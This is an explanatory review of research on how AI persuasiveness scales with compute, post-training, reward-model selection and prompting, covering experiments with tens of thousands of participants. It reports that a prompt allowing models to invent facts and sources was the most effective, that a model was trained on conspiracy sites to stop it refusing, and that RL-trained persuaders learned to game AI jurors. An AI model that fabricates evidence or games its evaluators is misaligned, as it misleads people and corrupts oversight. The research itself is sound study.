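# Does AI persuasion improve faster or slower than general AI capability?

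## What would it mean for persuasion to scale faster or slower than general capability?

On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might "lead to some very strange outcomes". Lee (2023) reported the post for Fox News a week later in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, and people who write about AI and persuasion still quote it.

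Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, can write a political argument or argue with a person, and some people change their minds as a result. They also write software, solve mathematical problems and help with research, and they have become much better at all three. If Altman was right that persuasion would advance first, its dangers will arrive early. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes two of them: harm to elections and democratic institutions, and an AI that cannot yet act in the world on its own but can talk people into acting for it.

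We can test the forecast against evidence only after defining "persuasion", "general intelligence" and "before". Even the obvious restatement, whether persuasion improves faster or slower than everything else, has at least four meanings, and their answers may differ.

### How developers build a model

A developer first pre-trains a model on an enormous body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Model size usually means the number of parameters. Size alone is an incomplete measure of scale, because a small model trained on a lot of text can be better than a larger one trained on little. Many researchers therefore prefer effective compute, an estimate of the total computation used in pre-training.

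Researchers commonly estimate a model's training compute as six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates that fit this rule exactly for all but one of its open models. The smallest model in the study has half a billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²¹ operations. The largest open model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly five thousand times as many. Because the range is so wide, researchers measure compute in tenfold steps.

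Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. A model that has only been pre-trained will continue a piece of text but follows instructions poorly. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good replies and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Two models with identical pre-training can behave very differently after post-training, and companies mostly keep their methods private.

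That secrecy makes it hard to tell what scale contributes. If a large model from one company is more persuasive than a small model from another, the cause may be the extra compute or the post-training. To hold post-training constant, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of many sizes the same light conversational training, on 100,000 example conversations. They call these models "chat-tuned". They also tested commercial models as released, which they call "developer post-trained". Results from the commercial models better reflect what people actually use, but make it harder to explain why it works.

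### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from randomised experiments. Researchers randomly assign a large number of people to a treatment group, which encounters the AI persuader, or a control group, which does not. Everyone then rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. If the treatment group averages 59 and the control group averages 50, the persuasive effect is 9 percentage points.

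The control group is needed because opinions also change for reasons other than the AI. Suppose both groups started at 48, and merely thinking about the issue raised them by two points. A researcher who looked only at the treated group would see a rise from 48 to 59 and credit the AI with 11 points instead of nine. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including factors nobody measured.

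The nine-point shift is an average, so every treated person may have moved by nine points, or one in five may have moved by 45 while the rest stayed where they were. It is also an estimate. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 500 people, the margin of error on the difference is about three points either way, which is too wide to distinguish two models that differ by one or two points. With ten times as many people per group, the margin falls to about one point. Adjusting for each person's starting opinion also reduces it, but persuasion studies still have to be very large to detect progress between models.

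The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues involved 76,977 British adults. Each participant was randomly assigned a political issue, answered three questions about it on the 0 to 100 scale and explained their view in writing. Those in the main treatment groups then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to move them towards a set position. Afterwards, all participants answered the same three questions again.

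*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier, simpler experiment, in which 25,982 Americans saw either a single message of roughly 200 words or no message, and gave their opinion only at the end. This is a static message, meaning a fixed text that the reader cannot answer. Results from static messages are not interchangeable with results from conversations, because in a conversation the persuader can respond to objections.

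The 2024 paper also explains why progress in persuasion is much harder to track than progress in mathematics. A computer can mark a mathematics test, but researchers can measure persuasiveness only by changes in real people's attitudes, so they need a new group of participants for each new model.

None of this measures the method of persuasion. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways that degrade a person's decision-making. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The two methods are easier to define than to separate in a transcript.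 For example, El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. A nine-point effect could come from either method or both.

### Measures of general capability

General capability has no single natural measure either. The simplest is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with an agreed scoring method. Benchmarks cost little to run and are repeatable, but each is informative for only part of a model's development. When every leading model scores near 100%, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, and researchers call it saturated.

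Composite indices get round this by joining many tests together. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

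On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 145 should score 50%, a model at 155 about 73%, and a model at 175 about 95%. Another ten index points add only three percentage points to the score. Because of this saturation, the index relies on harder tests to separate stronger models. A statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores.

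An index like this makes sense only if models that do well at one task tend to do well at others, and they mostly do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different subject categories. In practice, "general capability" means this shared element. The index can therefore miss specialists. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score while being very good in its own field, so a model trained purely to persuade could get an unremarkable score.

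Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

Time horizons have a more tangible unit. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, timed skilled people on a collection of tasks and then had AI models attempt the same ones. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length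 it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they measure something narrower than general capability. METR expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. It is also running short of long tasks, and regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

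Any claim about speed depends on a scale where equal distances mean equal gains, and general capability may not have one. Epoch intends its index to be linear, so that a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that benchmark data can support this, because scores may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Time horizons have a similar problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

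Persuasion is measured in points on an opinion scale that stops at 100, while capability is measured in index points with no upper limit or in hours of human work. These units can't be converted into one another, so saying that one improves "faster" requires some further standard of comparison.

### Four readings of the question

In a hypothetical example, each of four generations of a model uses ten times the pre-training compute of the one before. Skilled human persuaders achieve an effect of 10 points in the same experiment as the models, and skilled professionals score 80 on a broad test of general ability.

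| Generation | Persuasive effect as released | Effect with identical light post-training | General test score | Share of the public that discusses politics with it | Average shift across the whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 20 | 1% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 11 | 7 | 40 | 1% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 60 | 3% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 78 | 10% | 1.30 |

**Gain per tenfold increase in compute.** This reading isolates scale, so it uses the column with identical post-training, where persuasion gains one point per tenfold step. Researchers call this pattern diminishing returns, because each further point requires ten times as much compute as the last. Because developers have kept multiplying their compute, persuasion can still improve at regular intervals. The general test rises by about 20 points per step, but those scores are for the models as released, so a strict comparison would need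 test scores for the lightly trained versions as well.

**Gain per generation or per year** counts everything developers do, including post-training. Between the first two generations, persuasion rises from 60% to 110% of the human level, faster than general ability, which rises from 25% to 50%. Over the next two generations, persuasion rises only from 110% to 130%, while general ability nearly doubles. Whether persuasion appears to improve faster or slower therefore depends on which generations are compared.

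Another way to compare the two is by **which ability passed skilled people first**. In this made-up world, persuasion did so in the second generation, and general ability still has not by the fourth. This reading is closest to Altman's words, which are about the order of arrival rather than speed. He is right here even though persuasion improved more slowly in two of the three steps between generations. The result depends heavily on which people are used as the standard. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) separates the median person, the median professional, the best people alive and a level clearly beyond them. If the best human persuaders managed 12.5 points instead of 10, AI would pass them in the fourth generation instead of the second. General intelligence needs a human standard too, and people disagree at least as much about that one, which is part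 of why it is hard to say whether the forecast has come true.

**Growth of influence outside experiments.** Between the second and fourth generations, the persuasive effect rises by less than a fifth, from 11 points to 13, but the average shift across the public rises almost twelvefold because ten times as many people have the conversation. The reverse could happen just as easily if a model became much more persuasive but hardly anyone listened to it. Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it, and Tadepalli points out that study participants have already volunteered their attention. Everyone in a treatment group gets the message or the conversation, so an experiment effectively sets the share in the table's fifth column to 100%.

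## Do larger models write more persuasive messages?

Two studies from the spring of 2024 appear to disagree about whether larger models write more persuasive messages. In one, a model with seven billion parameters wrote political messages about as persuasive as those of the best commercial models at the time. In the other, each new generation of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was more persuasive than the last. Developers have long since replaced every model in both studies, so the results don't describe current models. But the first study isolated the effect of size better than a comparison of commercial products can, and it concluded that short texts might be close to a ceiling in persuasiveness.

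### The 24-model experiment

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with 25,982 Americans mentioned earlier, first released as a preprint in June 2024. The researchers tested 22 open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters and two commercial models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo.

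The open models came from five families. A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, usually with similar designs and training text, so models within a family differ mainly in size. To keep post-training the same as well, the researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained version of each model on the same 10,000 general-purpose examples of instructions and good replies. They did not train any model to persuade.

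Such light training might have left the open models less persuasive than they could have been. The researchers tested this in a pilot with 2,325 people, using Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Meta's own post-trained version was not significantly more persuasive than the versions the researchers had fine-tuned.

Each of the 24 models wrote three messages on each of ten policy issues, for a total of 720. Some of the assigned positions leaned left, such as abolishing the electoral college, and others leaned right, such as tightening border restrictions. Three-quarters of the participants read one AI message, 5% read a human-written message that had proved persuasive in earlier research, and 20% read no message.

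The researchers split the people who read AI-written messages equally between four groups of models, based on size. The group with the smallest models had 14 and the commercial group had two, so each of the smallest models got about 350 readers, while Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo got about 2,400 each.

### The fitted curve

A model of average size for the sample (37.9 billion parameters) moved its readers by an estimated 5.77 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.07 to 7.48. Larger models did better, and the researchers summarised the relationship as

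persuasive effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(number of parameters)

where ln is the natural logarithm. On this curve, the gain depends only on how many times larger one model is than another. A 70-billion-parameter model is ten times the size of a 7-billion-parameter one, and ln 10 is about 2.3, so the larger model should be 1.26 × 2.3 = 2.9 points more persuasive. The confidence interval for the coefficient runs from 0.65 to 1.87, so the gain could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 4.3 points. Another 2.9 points would take a model with 700 billion parameters. The first step costs 63 billion extra parameters and the second costs 630 billion.

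Despite these diminishing returns, a gain of 2.9 points is large, at half the average effect in the study. A logarithmic curve also never levels off, so it isn't by itself evidence of a ceiling. Nor would it show that persuasion lags behind other abilities, which may also need more and more compute for each gain.

Evidence for a ceiling has to come from the largest models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. Their developers haven't disclosed their sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. On the fitted curve, a model of that size should be 4.7 points more persuasive than one with seven billion. Yet neither was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. None of the 24 models wrote messages that were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones.

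The commercial models could still have been a couple of points more persuasive without the experiment detecting a significant difference. With 350 readers for the small model, the margin of error is roughly three points either way if opinions vary as much as in the earlier example.

### Would much larger models be much more persuasive?

In the journal version, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the logarithmic curve with four others in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They fitted these curves to individual readers' answers, so the numbers do not exactly match the 1.26 coefficient.

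| Curve | What happens as models keep growing | AIC, compared with the best | Average error in predicting an omitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Persuasion approaches a ceiling | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | Persuasion approaches a ceiling | +2.9 | 1.39 |
| Logarithmic | Each tenfold increase adds the same amount | +9.4 | 1.47 |
| Power law | Each tenfold increase adds more than the last | +11.3 | 1.51 |
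| Saturating growth | Persuasion approaches a ceiling | +95.4 | 3.17 |

AIC measures how well a curve fits the data, with a penalty for complexity, and lower is better. For the last column, the researchers left one model out, fitted the curve to the rest and checked how well it predicted the omitted model's result.

The log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits best overall, although the first four are close. The choice of curve greatly changes the predicted gains for larger models. Under the log-logistic curve, going from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion would add less than one point, and going to 30 trillion would add 1.25. Under a power law, the gain could be as much as five points. The researchers note that the difference between one point and five can matter in an election.

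This choice depends heavily on the two commercial models. If they had 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports suggested, the evidence for the S-shaped curves is stronger, because the extra size added so little persuasiveness. But their developers also gave them private post-training, while the open models all had the same light fine-tuning. If that post-training made them less persuasive, the curve would flatten for a reason unrelated to size. The researchers thought this unlikely, since persuasion is so close to other skills developers want, such as argument and creative writing. Both models also wrote every political message they were asked to write.

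The gain from model size also varied by issue. Messages about affirmative action had a fairly small effect, and increasing model size soon stopped helping much. Messages about veterans' healthcare had a much larger effect, which kept growing up to larger model sizes. A single curve for persuasion averages over these differences.

### Why were larger models more persuasive?

The researchers measured each message's length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and moral and emotional language, but none of these reliably predicted which models were more persuasive. So even if larger models use more emotional language or detail, and still larger models go further in the same direction, that may not make them more persuasive.

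What did predict it was a much cruder measure, which they call task completion. A message gets one point for each of three things:

- It mostly uses correct spelling, punctuation and grammar.
- It is mostly about the assigned issue.
- It mostly argues for the assigned side.

Two researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of the judgements. GPT-4 matched the human scores 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to score the whole set. Models that averaged two points or less had no measurable persuasive effect. The effect rose steeply between 2.5 and three points. Larger models scored higher, and both commercial models scored a perfect three.

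The researchers then added task completion to the statistical model that relates size to persuasion, to test whether larger models are still more persuasive than smaller ones with the same task completion score. The coefficient for size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

To see how this could happen, suppose any coherent message arguing the intended side of an issue moves readers by eight points, and a botched one doesn't move them. A small model that botches half of its messages averages four points, a larger one that botches 10% averages 7.2, and one that never fails averages eight. Size helps here only by preventing failures, so two models with the same failure rate are equally persuasive whatever their size, and enlarging a model that never fails adds nothing. If real models work this way, there is a limit to how persuasive short texts can be, and the commercial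 models of 2024 had already reached it.

### What the adjustment can and cannot show

Size still matters, because it improved task completion. In the made-up example, the estimated effect of size is zero after adjusting for failures, even though the largest model is four points more persuasive than the smallest and the entire difference comes from size.

Statisticians call an intermediate step like this a mediator. Adjusting for a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026, *Not always towards the null*). If the whole effect passes through the mediator, the adjusted estimate is exactly zero, however large the real effect is. The unadjusted estimate therefore still answers the practical question of whether a larger model writes more persuasive messages. It is a gain of about 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in size, within the range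 of sizes tested.

The adjusted result is also shaky evidence that model size works only through task completion, as the ceiling argument requires. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) show why in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, using a hypothetical civics class. Suppose the class makes many students more interested in politics, and researchers then compare only students whose interest is low. Those who stayed uninterested despite taking the class are harder to interest in politics than those who never took it, so the comparison undoes the balance that random assignment created.

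The same can happen with language models. A small model that writes as reliably as a large one is unusual, perhaps because it learned from better text. If better text also leads to better arguments, matching models by reliability compares unusually good small models with ordinary large ones, which could hide a real advantage of size. The researchers also had to use models that developers had already released, which differ in many ways besides size. Hackenburg and colleagues say that they did not design the experiment to test mediation and that the inference "should be held lightly".

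Another problem is that the task completion score has a maximum of three, so a dull message that stays on topic scores as high as a brilliant one. Among models that always score three, task completion can neither explain a difference in persuasiveness nor rule one out. The perfect scores in 2024 therefore show only that further gains in persuasiveness could no longer come from better task completion. They don't show whether larger models could become more persuasive in other ways, such as by choosing better arguments. The main evidence that they could not is the flattening of the curve at the top, which depends on two models of unknown size.

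### From "log scaling law" to "diminishing returns"

Hackenburg and colleagues made a more cautious claim in the journal version than in the preprint. The preprint's title referred to evidence of a "log scaling law", which is a specific formula. At that point, they had only tested whether adding one or two bends to the logarithmic line improved the fit, and it did not. When they later compared other curves, the logarithm was no longer the best description. The published title refers only to "diminishing returns" for single messages.

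The explanation also became more tentative. In the preprint's abstract, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models, and that further scaling "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of static messages. In the published abstract, they call task completion a "potential mediator" and say that further scaling "may not" help much. Their forecast, however, became more specific and in one respect more pessimistic about scale, because the S-shaped curve flattens faster than the logarithmic one.

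Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, described the result less cautiously. It told readers that the largest models' edge "wasn't due to some rhetorical magic" and came from writing legible, relevant messages more often. That may well be true, but the experiment could not establish it.

### Anthropic's comparison of Claude generations

On 9 April 2024, the day recruitment began for the 24-model experiment, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, by Esin Durmus and colleagues. They compared five Claude models from three generations. Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku were compact models, while Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus were larger and more capable.

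The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for each side. The models and human writers wrote arguments of about 250 words for these claims. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated the claim again. The persuasiveness score was the average change in rating.

In both the compact and larger model classes, each generation scored higher than the one before. Claude 3 Opus scored highest of the five models. The human writers' average was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic used four prompts, and the most effective one allowed the model to invent facts and sources.

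Anthropic described the result as a scaling trend in which models become more persuasive as they get "larger and more capable", but the experiment can't separate size from capability. A new generation may differ in size, training text and post-training all at once, and the study doesn't include parameter counts. The closest thing to a test of size is the comparison between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, which are from the same generation. Opus did better, but nobody outside the company knows how much larger it was or whether its post-training was the same. Compact models also improved between generations, which suggests that something besides size was helping, unless Haiku was also much larger than its predecessor.

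The measurements were also noisy. Three people read each argument, giving about 670 ratings per model, and most participants changed their opinion by at most one point. *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, a reanalysis of the released data, found that when two people read the same argument and started with the same opinion, one person's change of opinion only weakly predicted the other's. Averaging over hundreds of ratings reduces this noise, but small differences between successive model generations remain uncertain.

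The study also lacked an ordinary control group. Instead, some participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their opinions hardly changed. This shows that people weren't answering at random, but it is weak evidence of how much they would have changed their answers on an unfamiliar policy question simply because they were asked twice or wanted to seem open-minded. Any such change would inflate all the scores, though probably by about the same amount for every model, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

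The two studies are compatible. The 24-model experiment mostly estimates the gain from size when post-training stays the same, while Anthropic's comparison measures the gain per generation, whatever caused it. In both, Claude 3 Opus was about as persuasive as the human writers.

### Later studies of written messages

Language models can surpass human writers at short persuasive texts, not just match them. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), participants read social media posts asking for charitable donations and could donate part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5's appeals outperformed those by people with a background in behavioural science in one experiment and by members of the public in the other. Donation appeals are a different task from political argument, and results from a single model can't show whether size was responsible.

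Some researchers have one model try to persuade another instead of recruiting people, but their results conflict. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models were better at persuading a small Llama model. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), going from 1.8 billion to 14 billion parameters within the Qwen1.5 family brought marginal gains and sometimes slight losses. Neither result is strong evidence about persuading people, because when Anthropic tried using models as judges, the models' scores correlated poorly with human judgements.

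*Measuring And Improving Persuasiveness Of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025) also found that persuasiveness rises with size, but that training can make smaller models more persuasive too. The 24-model experiment deliberately left out such training. It also left out conversation. In the later British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5.

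## In conversation, what adds more persuasion, a larger model or different training?

The British experiments, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, covered both conversation and training for persuasion. The researchers concluded that the persuasiveness of near-future AI will probably depend more on post-training and prompting than on scale.

For the leading commercial models of 2025, the study's evidence mostly supports the claim that different training adds more persuasion than a larger model. Across all the models tested, however, model size made a bigger difference than any training method.

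The researchers ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. The first mainly compared models of different sizes, the second tested ways of training models to persuade, and the third focused on commercial models. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people joined more than one, so the number of different people was 42,357. The conversations covered 707 political positions and lasted nine minutes on average.

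The main figures match those in the July 2025 preprint, but the framing is slightly milder. In the preprint's abstract, Hackenburg and colleagues called their conclusion about scale "contrary to popular concerns", a phrase they later dropped.

### Larger models with the same training

In the first experiment, the researchers gave ten open models the same light conversational training. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, moved people by 1.2 points, which is barely distinguishable from no effect. The largest, with 405 billion, moved them by 8.7. The line that best fits the chat-tuned models is

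persuasive effect = constant + 1.83 × log₁₀(effective compute)

so each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.83 points, with a 95% interval from 1.42 to 2.25. The largest model used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest, or 3.7 tenfold steps, which should make it 6.8 points more persuasive. The actual difference was 7.5 points, more than any training method, prompt or form of personalisation produced.

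The gains may shrink at the top of the range. The researchers also fitted a flexible curve, which predicted results left out of the fit slightly better than the straight line did, but not by enough for them to prefer it. Two of the models used roughly 7 × 10²³ operations and averaged 6.3 points. Each tenfold increase in operations added about 2.5 points between the smallest model and these two, and about 1.4 points between these two and the largest. With so few models, the difference could be due to chance.

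Those two mid-range models also show that compute does not fully predict persuasiveness. Llama 8B and Qwen1.5-32B used almost the same amount, and the researchers gave them identical post-training, yet Qwen shifted people's views by 7.4 points and Llama by 5.2. Qwen has four times as many parameters but was trained on about a quarter as much text.

In the 24-model experiment on static messages, a tenfold increase in parameters added 2.9 points, compared with 1.83 points in conversation for a tenfold increase in compute. These results don't show what Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, that conversation may benefit more from scale than static messages do. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models, countries and measures of scale.

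### Why the commercial models are hard to interpret

For models as their developers released them, the same calculation gives a gain of only 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval includes no benefit from scale and, only just, the full benefit seen in the chat-tuned models.

The estimate depends on seven models, and the compute figures for five of them are outsiders' estimates. For GPT-4.5, the researchers multiplied an estimate for GPT-4 by ten, because industry insiders had suggested that ratio.

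A bigger problem is that post-training varies along with scale. xAI's Grok-3 probably used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o, but it moved people by 9.1 points, while the March 2025 release of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8. Extra compute may no longer help, or it may have helped Grok-3 a good deal while OpenAI's post-training helped GPT-4o even more. The slope for commercial models is significantly flatter than the one for chat-tuned models, by 1.39 points per tenfold increase in compute, but both explanations are consistent with that difference.

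The choice of slope greatly affects forecasts. With all models pooled, each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13), so the researchers predict a gain of 3.19 points from a hundred times the compute of the leading models of 2025. But the pooled slope depends heavily on small open models. If the slope for commercial models is right, the same increase would add only about 0.6 points.

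### What developers' own training adds

The paper gives little attention to its cleanest comparison, between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B that had the same pre-training. The version with the researchers' light training moved people by 6.3 points, while the one with Alibaba's own post-training moved them by 8.7. Based on the trend line for chat-tuned models, gaining those 2.4 points from scale would take about 20 times as much compute. In the pilot for the 24-model experiment, Meta's own post-training had brought no significant advantage in written messages, so post-training may matter more in conversation.

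Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise a different pair of models, the August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o, which they believe are equal in scale. The March release was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the 3.19 points they predict from a hundredfold increase in compute. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, repeats the comparison.

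It is safer to say that the newer post-training added about as much persuasion as a hundredfold increase in compute than to say it added more. The 3.5-point gap is an average over all conversations with each release, including those in which a second model helped choose the replies. Between the unmodified releases, the gap was 3.15 points. If the slope for chat-tuned models is the better guide, a hundredfold increase in compute would add 3.66 points.

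That is still a striking result for seven months' work on one product. But it compares only two releases, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which change caused the gain. Other updates may add much less, or make a model less persuasive.

### Training models to persuade

In the second experiment, the researchers tried two methods of making a small and a large Llama model more persuasive. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a reward model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, the Llama model generated at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

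| Persuasive effect (points) | Neither method | Fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

The reward model added 2.3 points on average. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the "most persuasive" conversations added 0.3, which is not statistically significant. This may be partly because some of those conversations involved people who were easy to persuade, so a model could learn little from imitating them.

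The large Llama model used about 50 times as much compute as the small one, which made it 1.7 points more persuasive. Adding the reward model to the small Llama model made it 3.0 points more persuasive with no extra pre-training. This 51% gain was the largest from any method in the study, and it made the small model as persuasive as the August release of GPT-4o, which moved people by 8.6 points in the same experiment.

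Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems, which is a problem for rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. But the reward model that chose the small model's replies was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The experiment shows that an eight-billion-parameter model can produce very persuasive replies if it gets a dozen attempts at each one, but not that a small system could pick out the best attempt without help.

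Commercial models gained much less from the reward model, an average of 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models generate more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They think a better reward model could achieve more, because theirs only compared replies written under the same instructions and so could not choose, for example, between a personal story and a list of statistics.

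Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found almost the opposite pattern: fine-tuning helped, and a further stage of training on people's reactions did not. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political issues. One group read neutral texts, one read arguments by GPT-4, and the other three read arguments by successive versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model:

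- The first version had learned from conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive texts.
- The second had also learned from examples of persuasive arguments.
- The third had then gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments.

Training on persuasive arguments increased the average change in opinion from 0.10 to 0.18 on the researchers' agreement scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation added only 0.03 standard deviations.

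This is weak evidence against the British result. A model just trained on conspiracy websites may argue badly, so the fine-tuning could have restored ordinary competence instead of adding unusual persuasiveness. GPT-4's arguments were also no more persuasive than the neutral texts, even though the researchers told it to be persuasive and gave it information about each reader. That is hard to reconcile with most other studies and suggests that something about the texts or the measurement made persuasion difficult to detect.

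The null result for preference optimisation isn't conclusive either. With about 175 people per group, the margin of error is roughly ±0.2 standard deviations. The training pairs also came from the ratings in Anthropic's 2024 study, where one reader's change of opinion was a poor guide to another's, so many of the "more persuasive" arguments may have won by chance. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not publish their planned analysis in advance.

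Reinforcement learning has produced much larger gains, but in tests on AI listeners. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, a London criminal court. Another model acted as the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each argument. With a stubborn juror that started at 10%, training increased the average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points for a model with four billion parameters, and from 37 to 86 for one with eight billion. The larger model ended up with no advantage, but the largest possible shift was 90 points, which left little room for one.

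*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a small model trained to persuade. The four-billion-parameter model won full acceptance in 52.5% of cases, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models given only prompts. The listeners in these tests also appear to be language models.

We should not expect similar gains with people, because a model can learn the quirks of the particular listener it trains against. The prosecutor models in Wei and colleagues' study, for example, learned to write lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". This suits an AI juror that reports a number after every turn, but it seems unlikely to work on a person.

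### Prompts, personalisation and facts

A prompt changes a model's behaviour without further training. In all three British experiments, the researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and the others added a strategy. The table shows the results of the third experiment, including information density, which is the number of fact-checkable claims the model made per conversation.

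| Strategy | Effect compared with the basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely from all the strategies | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Basic prompt | 0 | 4.3 |
| Tell stories | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Stress that other people agree | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Appeal to the listener's moral values | −1.8 | 2.1 |
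| Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −3.5 | 2.4 |

Across the three experiments, the information prompt had an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Several techniques that political campaigners use with some success did worse than no strategy, though they may still work for human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may see AI as less empathetic, which would especially weaken a listening strategy.

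Personalisation had little effect. The researchers tried giving models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, fine-tuning models on conversations that included personal details, and giving such details to the reward model. These methods added 0.4 points on average, and each added less than one point, well below the gain from the information prompt or from a tenfold increase in compute.

Strategies that led to more claims were generally more persuasive. The estimated correlation is 0.77, but the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be weak or nearly perfect. On average, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points.

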